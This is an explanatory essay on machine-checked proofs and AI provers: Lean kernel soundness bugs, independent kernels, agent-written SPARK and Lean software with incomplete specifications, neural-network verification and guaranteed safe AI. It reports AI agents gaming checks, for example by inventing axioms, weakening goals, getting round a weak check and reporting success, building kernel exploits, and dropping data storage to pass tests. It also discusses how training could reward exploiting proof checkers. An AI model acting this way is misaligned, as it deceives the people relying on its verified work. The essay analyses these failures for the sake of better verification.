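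Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the same four tests on 26 Lean files supporting pages on an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and 13 claims on the website went beyond what the files proved. The sample is small and AI agents did the reading, but the main problem was that people would have believed the proofs showed more than they did, rather than a fault in the kernel.

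### From a list of axioms to a second kernel

The simplest check lists the axioms that a proof uses. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one:

```
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : Nat, n = n + 1

theorem two_is_three : (2 : Nat) = 3 := shortcut 2

#print axioms two_is_three
```

The kernel accepts this theorem because it does follow from the axiom. The last line makes Lean list the axioms that the theorem depends on, including `shortcut`. Most Lean mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so any other name in the list needs an explanation. If a proof has a gap, the list includes `sorryAx`, even if the gap is in a lemma several files away. In Lean, this check would have exposed the axioms that CryptoProver's agent invented.

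Checking a proof can't show that the theorem means what it appears to mean. Lean lets a file change its own notation, so a submission could make `≤` stand for something that is always true. The theorem would then look right, and its proof would use no suspicious axioms.

The strictest check in the Lean reference manual is a tool called comparator. It makes sure that a submission proves the intended theorem by comparing its theorem statement with one the user writes in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as data, and the kernel then checks that data outside the sandbox. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper does a similar job for the Signal proofs.

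Isolation matters because a submission can attack the software around the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual check marks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel's rules.

Comparator stops attacks that need to run in the same process as the kernel, such as the one based on Hulin's bug. It would not have stopped the Collatz disproof, because the invalid definition survived the export and the kernel outside the sandbox had the same bug. Catching that disproof requires a second kernel that does not share the bug.

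Suppose two kernels each wrongly accept a particular bad proof with probability 1%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. But kernels can share mistakes. lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. The calculation also assumes that nobody is looking for a proof that fools both, as Kumar's did.

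Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. OpenAI's exploits weakened this criticism within weeks, since nanoda rejected two of them. But the exploits came from a deliberate search, so they show that a second kernel can stop an attack, not that one has caught a mistake in ordinary use.

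*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command introduced in October that rechecks a project with Lean's official kernel and four others. One of the others, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of `False`, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The official kernel checked that proof, so con-leche's guarantee isn't fully independent of the official kernel.

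con-leche could also go wrong if the compiler that builds it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and used Aeneas, the tool from the SymCrypt project, to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages to go unnoticed. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Breitner recalls that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

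### Do stronger provers strain the checker?

When training rewards a prover for every proof the kernel accepts, a proof that exploits a bug earns as much as a valid one. Suppose an attempt finds a valid proof with probability p and an exploit with probability e. The exploit's share of the rewards is

e / (p + e)

If the chance p of finding a real proof is 10% and the chance e of finding the exploit is 0.001%, about one reward in 10,000 comes from the exploit. If the statement is so hard that p is also 0.001%, half of the rewards come from the exploit, and if the statement is false, all of them do. The exploit could then spread through training, because a proof of `False` solves every problem in the training set, while a real proof technique helps with only some of them.

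In February 2026 Adomas Baliuka raised this possibility in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), but knew of no language model that had cheated on a benchmark in this way. After the Collatz case, de Moura expected more trouble. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) quotes his comment that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Breitner wrote in December that he had still not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

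That is somewhat reassuring, but agents have had easier ways to cheat, such as the invented axioms and weakened goals in the cryptography projects. Checking axiom lists and comparing statements blocks those methods, which leaves kernel bugs as one of the few that still work. OpenAI's agent has shown that models can build such an exploit when asked. A developer who uses the same kernel to train and evaluate a prover might not notice that the prover has learned to cheat.

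The kernel is small and fixed. It applies the same rules to a proof of five lines and to one of 13 million, so it doesn't have to grow as provers get stronger. Fixing a bug protects all later proofs, and anyone can write another kernel, which AI makes easier. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one that Claude Code wrote entirely by itself, though it doesn't yet support all of Lean. The arena runs 36 checkers on shared tests, including bad proofs that they should reject. Developers could also give a reward only when several kernels accept a proof, which would make an exploit much harder to find by chance.

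Paulson objects that Lean's kernel is larger than it needs to be. The kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. Isabelle and HOL Light construct such types from simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem. This takes developers more work but leaves less code to trust. Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and Paulson recommends HOL Light, or its verified version Candle, to people who care most about soundness.

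Long proofs can also complicate a kernel indirectly, because users want it to run faster. The bug in the stored comparisons came from an attempt to save time. But a kernel can be both fast and reliable. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Checking long proofs quickly and reliably is a real engineering problem, but developers can solve it once for everyone, whereas people have to review a new specification for each program.

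### The cost of running the checks

How much time and memory a kernel needs to check a proof is a separate problem from whether its answer can be trusted. Even a correct kernel can run out of memory before it gives an answer, and an unsound one can give a wrong answer in a second.

con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight threads. At the same rate, the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof would take

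100 s × 13 / 2.5 = 520 s

or about nine minutes. Compiling that proof took almost six hours on 96 cores, largely because Lean has to run the tactics and build the proof terms before a kernel can recheck them. The nine minutes are only a projection, since de Moura says that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to projects this large. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion. At con-leche's rate, a billion lines would take about 11 hours.

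The Lean team is working on more compact exports and on rechecking only what has changed. Until those are ready, the largest AI-written proofs will be the hardest to run through several kernels, even though nobody is likely to read them in full.

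## Proved programs that were still wrong

A program can still be wrong after a flawless checker has accepted its proof, because the specification may leave out something important.

At secunet, a German security company, AI agents wrote and verified a large collection of security software. Philipp (2026) reports in *The Prover Is the Judge* that the collection passed all 49,280 of its proof obligations, the separate statements a prover has to establish. It still contained a faulty encryption routine and an SSH program that could not exchange a single encrypted packet with other SSH software.

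### 49,280 obligations in Ada/SPARK

The agents wrote in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for verification. SPARK's prover, GNATprove, generates many obligations from the code alone. For the expression `A (I + 1)`, which reads an element of an array, one obligation is that I + 1 doesn't overflow and another is that the result is a valid position in A. To prove that a function returns the right result, somebody must also write a contract that defines the right result. SMT solvers then try to prove each obligation.

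Philipp's agents, which ran on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, started from plain-language descriptions or published standards. They wrote tests, contracts and code, ran GNATprove, and used its error messages to decide whether to fix the code, complete a contract or strengthen a loop invariant. A person chose among the agents' proposals and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code or proofs. At one point an agent got around a weak check and reported success, but human review caught it.

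The agents also checked what the proofs did not cover. They compared the programs' results with official test data, connected the programs to independent ones such as OpenSSH, and measured whether running times depended on secret data.

| Part | What the proofs cover | Lines of code | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Correct results for hash functions, AES and X25519; otherwise no run-time errors | 33,100 | 34,820 |
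| Certificate authority | Correct parsing; otherwise no run-time errors | 17,300 | 2,696 |
| TLS 1.3 and chat client | No run-time errors | 15,000 | 3,496 |
| IKEv2, for private networks | No run-time errors | 6,700 | 2,039 |
| SSH | No run-time errors | 3,800 | 1,190 |
| Hash map | Correct results | 1,800 | 5,039 |

The total number of obligations is a poor measure of how much the proofs guarantee. The hash map, which a person wrote and specified, has 2.8 obligations per line, while the SSH program has 0.3. For all the protocol programs and quantum-resistant algorithms, the proofs show only that the code avoids errors such as overflows and invalid memory access.

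ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of model usage. At seL4's labour rate the supervision would cost about $1,200, so human time was the larger expense. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable version of FrodoKEM, which took six hours of supervision here:

240 / 6 = 40

Philipp lowers this factor to about 20 to allow for extra review and for work on the agents' instructions, and says the comparison is only illustrative. Philipp also compares the cost of proving that FrodoKEM has no run-time errors, a proof that did not reveal a serious bug.

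### Two bugs that no obligation covered

FrodoKEM encodes a secret as 64 numbers. Its smallest version stores two bits in each number, 128 bits in total, and the larger versions store three or four. The agent's routine always stored two. It never overflowed or read outside an array, so it satisfied every proof obligation. It also passed the official tests for the smallest version, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

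Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the specification was incomplete rather than wrong. FrodoKEM's proofs cover only run-time errors, so no proof obligation specified what the encoder should produce.

The SSH bug was in the calculation of encryption keys. The standard, RFC 4253, defines each key as

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

where ‖ joins pieces of data. K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the handshake, and X is a letter that distinguishes the keys from one another. The agent swapped two of the inputs:

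HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The handshake with OpenSSH succeeded because it uses H but none of these keys. The first encrypted packet then came out as garbage. Testing the agent's program against itself would have missed the bug, because both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys. The mistake made the program incompatible with other software but probably did not expose any secrets.

A contract that contained the formula from RFC 4253 would have caught the swap. But if an agent misread the standard and wrote both the contract and the code, both could contain the same swap, and the proof would succeed. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications. This would remove one source of misreading, though the errors in libcrux's formal specification of ML-KEM show that formal specifications need checking too.

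### What lean-zip's theorem covers

lean-zip is a Lean version of the compression library zlib, which AI agents wrote and proved with little human guidance. In February 2026 de Moura announced its main theorem. For every array d of fewer than 2^30 bytes (1 GB) and every 8-bit compression level v,

decompress(compress(d, v)) = ok d

Here "ok d" means that decompression succeeds and returns d, the original data. The size limit made the proof easier and has nothing to do with compression. A version in a June presentation from Lean lets the user choose the maximum output size instead.

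The theorem doesn't require the output to be smaller than the input, or to be in a format that other programs can read. A program that does nothing has the same round-trip property:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

lean-zip does compress, and it passed zlib's existing tests. The gap matters more when agents use the theorem as a safeguard while they optimise the code. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, reports that agents repeatedly changed lean-zip and checked the proof after each change. In one benchmark it compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust library. An agent that had to satisfy only the round-trip theorem could go much faster by compressing less, so somebody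 has to measure the size of the output as well. Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed every test.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for errors in lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code had proofs, then asked Claude to attack it. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105 million times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but did find two bugs outside the part the theorem covers.

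The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. A damaged ZIP file can declare a size of 2^64 − 1, and then

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23

which wraps round to 23 in a 64-bit number. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. A file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this. Lean fixed the bug in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April 2026, and such a request now produces an out-of-memory error.

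The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP files and has no theorems. The parser tried to allocate as much memory as a file's declared size, without checking that size, so a tiny file with a declared size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the declared size first.

### Four ways to miss a bug

These failures are of different kinds, and the differences affect what it would cost to prevent them.

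The FrodoKEM and SSH bugs involved a missing property. The gaps are harder to see in an example from Langley, in which language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a table used to decompress Zstandard files. The theorem assumes that the function returns a table, so a function that never returned one would satisfy it. The properties also determine how many entries each symbol gets but not their order, and a table in the wrong order would decode files incorrectly. Langley uses three sample tables from the standard as ordinary tests, which help to fill these gaps.

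A wrong property covers the right subject but describes it incorrectly. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines a contract that an AI wrote and the verifier accepted. The contract is for a function that swaps the case of letters and leaves other characters alone. It requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some uppercase letter, so a function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would satisfy that requirement. It also forbids valid inputs such as "+".

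Tolmach and Klaus quote an example in which an AI translator had to express the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45.) The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem covers no cases and the false claim can be proved.

The overflow in Lean's runtime occurred because Lean's logic models arrays as unlimited in size, while the runtime calculated sizes with 64-bit numbers. A model of a program can likewise differ from the real code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude to model the Etcd database's version of Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper. Frontier models in that benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

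The archive parser was part of the unproved code surrounding the proved code. Philipp's programs also rely on unproved code. GNATprove doesn't check the code that supplies their network connections and random numbers, and the compiler that translates everything is unverified.

Making proofs easier to produce can reduce the last two kinds of failure. Teams can prove more of the surrounding code, or reason about the compiled program as the Signal team did. It helps less with missing and wrong properties, because a prover can't determine on its own what people want the program to do.

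### Does specification become the bottleneck?

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs take less work, the bottleneck moves to choosing what to prove, which assumptions to make and how to model the program. For example, the seL4 team spent 11 person-years on proofs specific to the kernel and 0.5 on writing the specifications. If those proofs had taken no work, the total would have fallen 23-fold, from 11.5 to 0.5 person-years, and better provers could not have reduced it further.

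Tolmach and Klaus also write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. The recorded half a person-year doesn't support this, unless designing the kernel or modelling the C language counts as specification work. But that figure leaves out the hundreds of corrections the team made to the specifications during the proof.

Review may be harder to speed up than writing. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that checking specifications is the central bottleneck because only the user can say what is correct. The Signal proof, for example, had 26,000 lines that people had to trust.

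Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes other bottlenecks. Verification projects use dozens of incompatible models of the C language, and proofs in one system, such as the Verus proofs about Signal's curve library, seldom work in another. Galois calls for shared definitions of programming languages and for verified compilers and translators. Building these would take a huge amount of work, but many programs could share them, whereas each program needs its own specification of its particular requirements.

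### How well AI writes specifications

One reply to Tolmach and Klaus is that AI can write the specifications too. AI can at least draft them cheaply. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that experts needed several person-weeks to write and review Rocq specifications for 164 small functions. If that means four weeks, each specification took about an hour, or $75 at seL4's rate. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) limited AI agents to $2.50 per specification.

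Agarwal and colleagues had AI agents specify 581 programming-contest problems in Verus. Hidden tests checked whether each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected everything else. Many of the tests came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. All three models are now well behind the frontier, so current models may do considerably better.

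Writing a correct program was often easier than specifying one. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly and that have only one correct output for each input. The same model wrote correct Python programs for 153 of them.

A user without hidden tests could ask an AI to review the specifications, but this works only moderately well. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 wrong specifications that it had written. It had also written about 336 correct ones. Even if it approved all of those, the share of approved specifications that were wrong would be

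49 / (336 + 49) ≈ 13%

or about one in eight.

Yang and colleagues report a far lower success rate. Their test requires a language model to prove in Rocq that a specification accepts hundreds of correct outputs, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 28%. But when Gemini tried the same kind of proof with the human-written specifications, it succeeded for only 30% of them. The low score is therefore mainly evidence that the proofs were hard, and tells us little about whether AI writes worse specifications than people do.

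In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 13,716 AI-written programs with contracts and proofs. Of those that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. The checks looked for contracts that rule out nothing, tested contracts on sample inputs and outputs, and compared them with reference contracts. One typical contract, for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. For a collection of [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

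A warning can appear even when the AI made no mistake. Verus may fail to prove two contracts equivalent even when they are, and a reference contract can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious references from 762 and found likely defects in 36 of them. After they repaired one, it matched 10 of the 11 AI-written contracts that had failed the comparison.

### Comparing independent versions

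Philipp suggests having several agents work separately from the same standard, so that one agent's misreading shows up as a disagreement. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested a similar approach on clinical trial eligibility rules. One AI turned the rules into a specification, another wrote a program from the same text, and Dafny checked whether the two matched. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, they matched in 59.3% of cases, the highest rate among four pairs of models.

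That figure probably understates how well two agents can agree. Maji told the first to follow the wording literally and the second to infer what the doctors meant, so the instructions themselves created some disagreement. In an earlier version, both agents received the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs matched on the first attempt. That agreement is weak evidence that the programs were correct, because both agents would repeat any mistake in the list.

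Separate attempts at writing a specification can share a mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. In 30 attempts, a model wrote the correct specification five times and the same wrong one eight times. A vote among the attempts would have chosen the wrong one, which allowed −1 as an answer for every list.

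Dai and colleagues have an AI model write each specification in two artificial languages that force it to structure the statement differently. They accept the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming problems, the accepted specifications that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of deliberately faulty programs. For the best competing method, the figures were 92.8% and 78.3%. This is good evidence that AI can help check specifications as well as write them, though the problems were small and clearly described.

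### Failed proofs and planted bugs

De Moura argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions, because some obligations turn out to be impossible to prove. This works well when a specification requires too much of the program. For example, if the contract for an SSH key has the right formula and the code swaps two inputs, the proof fails and somebody investigates.

A proof attempt won't expose a specification that requires too little, because a program that meets a strong requirement also meets every weaker one. Excluding valid inputs also makes a proof easier. The case-swapping contract had both faults, and the verifier reported no error. Wrongly excluded inputs may be discovered later, when another function needs to pass one and its own proof fails, but this can't happen with a program's outermost function, which has no verified caller.

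Planting bugs, as in the Signal test, is a better way to find weak specifications. If the proof still succeeds after a developer deliberately breaks the program, the specification has a gap. Swapping H and X in a correct SSH program would have shown that its proofs did not cover the key formula. *SpecRL* (2026) scores a specification by the share of planted wrong outputs it rejects, and uses that score as a reward to train models to write better specifications.

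The score depends on which bugs somebody plants. In VerusEval, only 63.2% of the contracts that passed every test with sample inputs and outputs could be proved equivalent to the reference. Some of the rest may be equivalent but unproved, while others probably contain mistakes that the samples missed. AI-written tests can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026), which had AI agents write programs to check other agents' work, found that these checkers were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. People can at least notice when a checker is too strict, because it rejects work they know is good.

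### Properties that need little writing

Developers can avoid much of the specification work by proving a general property such as "never crashes", as Anthropic and Theorem did for 123 libraries. SPARK generates the proof obligations for such properties automatically. Trying to prove that all of lean-zip never crashes, given a realistic memory limit, would have exposed the bug in the archive parser without anyone having to define a correct ZIP file.

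The secunet collection shows the limits of this approach. The faulty FrodoKEM encoder and the SSH program had both been proved free of run-time errors. A proof would have caught their bugs only if somebody had specified the encoder's output and the key formula. Each specification takes only a few lines, and the standards already contain both. For software with no such standard, somebody would first have to decide what the software should do.

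## Proofs about neural networks

People often train a neural network because they cannot write down what a program should do. Nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a cat, but a developer can collect thousands of labelled photographs and run a training procedure that adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. The result is a long list of numbers, called weights, set by the training procedure rather than by a programmer.

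A network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and a language-model prover could probably verify it. But that proof wouldn't show that the network is good at recognising cats, for example, because that depends on the weights.

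A proof about hand-written code can follow the programmers' design. For example, the invariant that every pointer in a seL4 scheduling queue leads to a real thread expresses what the programmers intended when they designed the queues. Training does not give a neural network's weights a comparable design. One neuron may play a part in several unrelated tasks, and two networks that do the same job equally well can have very different weights. According to a Topos Institute slide deck (2025) on Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, proving such properties directly in a proof assistant is infeasible because networks are massive and have "no semantically meaningful subcomponents".

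### What automatic verifiers can prove

Specialised verifiers get around this by calculating what a network can output on a limited set of inputs. The property they check most often is robustness. Cordeiro (2025) recounts in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that even very accurate networks can change their answer after a change to an image that is too small for a person to notice. A robustness theorem states that, for a given image and a small number ε, the network gives the right label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε.

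A network with one input x and two neurons shows how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges gives only y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose because the neurons can't both reach 1 for the same x. The verifier can split the range at 0. The first neuron gives 0 when x is negative and the second gives 0 when x is positive, so y is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

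Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could require 2^50 cases, or about a quadrillion. Good verifiers compute tighter bounds to avoid most of this splitting, but that doesn't always work. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually use methods that never prove anything false but sometimes give no answer.

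An annual competition, VNN-COMP, measures the progress of these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The table gives some examples.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary | Time limit per problem |
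|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 minutes on average |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. This success rate depends on which problems people submit. In a separate test, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The classifiers had been trained to make proofs easier, but 5% of the properties still timed out. The worst case was a wide network that labelled 85.4% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN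 proved robustness for 60.3% of the images, and 14.3% timed out.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much a theorem about it covers. If a network has only a few inputs, a theorem can cover every input it might receive. One benchmark includes safety properties of small control systems across their entire range of states, which have two to six dimensions. A robustness theorem for an image classifier, by contrast, covers only tiny changes to one image, so proving robustness for many images guarantees nothing about a new one.

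Language models are even harder to verify. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 1,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Their inputs are also harder to cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. A practical proof needs a set of inputs with enough structure that it can handle many of them at once.

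### Who checks the verifier

Most answers in the competition are not checked by anything like Lean's kernel. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but users have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Rounding is one difficulty, since many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the hardware that runs the network rounds numbers.

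Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal, and researchers have built some of the parts it needs. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a checker and a proof that it is sound. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens a verifier's proofs by 37–82% on average, which cuts the time to check them by up to 88%. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks in Lean and can check certificates for bounds that other tools have calculated.

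Such checks matter more now that AI writes verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It came second, with 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344, and had no recorded wrong answers. AI wrote the tool that searches for proofs, not the proofs themselves. Published work that applies a language-model prover to a trained network's weights is still hard to find, though nothing in principle prevents it.

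### Compact proofs of a small transformer

A verifier treats a network's weights as numbers to plug into formulas. Mechanistic interpretability means working out, from the weights, what algorithm the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works could shorten a proof about it.

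Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The network has one layer and 8,320 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each copy's accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

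Each proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The other is a run of that program on the actual weights. The run is much the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
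|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately, allowing for cancellation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound parts separately, without allowing for it | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on everything requires no understanding, but each extra number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64. The shorter proofs rely on how the network finds the maximum. It gives each number a share of its attention and mostly copies whichever number gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.44. For the input 20, 17, 17, 17, the share that goes to 20 is therefore about

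3.44³ / (3.44³ + 3) ≈ 93%

For 20, 19, 19, 19 it is only 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) ≈ 53%, which makes close contests the hard ones.

Because attention produces a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them would alone. For the input 5, 9, 20, 7, the proof only needs to check simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7, which keep the largest number and the last one but use at most one other value. If the network outputs 20 on all the simpler inputs, it must output 20 on the original. Checking only the simpler inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter. The proved accuracy drops because the network sometimes fails on a simpler input even though it gets the original right, and the proof must count the original as a failure.

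Checking parts of the network separately saves more work but can weaken the result. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. Their total is always 0, but the lowest value of the first part is 0 and the lowest value of the second is −10, so separate checks prove only that the total is at least −10. Somebody who knows that both parts depend on y can group the terms so that they cancel. In the transformer, a trick of this kind raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length.

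Understanding the network made proofs shorter, and a more accurate account of it made the bounds tighter. But even on this tiny task, the shortest useful proofs guaranteed only 70% accuracy, well below the true figure.

### Why small errors spoil a short proof

The transformer's attention follows one rule almost exactly, which is that larger numbers get more attention. In the matrix that determines attention between numbers, the component for this rule is about 620 times as strong as the next one. A proof that keeps only this component should lose very little.

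However, this matrix is the product of several smaller ones. When Gross and colleagues simplified the smaller matrices one at a time, each simplification introduced only a small error. They didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case in the proof. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

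A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,024 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about

√1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32

A proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 1,024 × 0.01 = 10.24, which is 32 times as much. If this happens in three successive layers, the allowance can be 32³, or about 33,000, times too large.

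Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless noise" and suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, a stronger prover might not help much, because it can find a short proof only if one exists.

Later work has made progress without removing the problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) cites a 2025 result on networks trained to do a kind of algebra, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. It also describes how one could in principle build a compact proof from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Its bound on the error after each layer has the form

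new error ≤ K × old error + error added by this layer

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 in each of 20 layers, the bound on the first layer's error would grow about a millionfold. The paper also proposes a way to measure the part of the error that comes from several features sharing a neuron.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on the attention in the first two of the 12 layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. GPT-2 is much larger than the four-number transformer, but the result is much narrower, because it covers only small neighbourhoods of individual inputs, while Gross and colleagues proved something about every possible input.

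Researchers still rarely understand even very small networks fully. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, according to a summary, 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*. ARC's own *AlgZoo* presents the rest as test cases and suggests that networks with a few hundred weights must become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a model with billions.

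ARC is also trying to replace worst-case proofs with estimates. If errors usually cancel, an estimate that assumes they do will be far closer to the truth than a worst-case bound. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that such a method can beat running the network on random inputs. Those networks had random weights, so the method may not work as well on trained ones. An estimate can also be wrong about a particular network, so it is a poor substitute for proof when an attacker is looking for cases where the estimate fails.

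### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The theorem about the four-number transformer was hard to prove but easy to state, whereas many of the things people want from AI are hard even to state. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. They argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide this kind of evidence, and they expect AI to help produce the proofs.

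In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but about 80% of the risk in Mars missions comes from causes other than software. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people is much harder than modelling a landing. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also asks how a user could know that a proof about a chatbot describes the system they reach over the internet.

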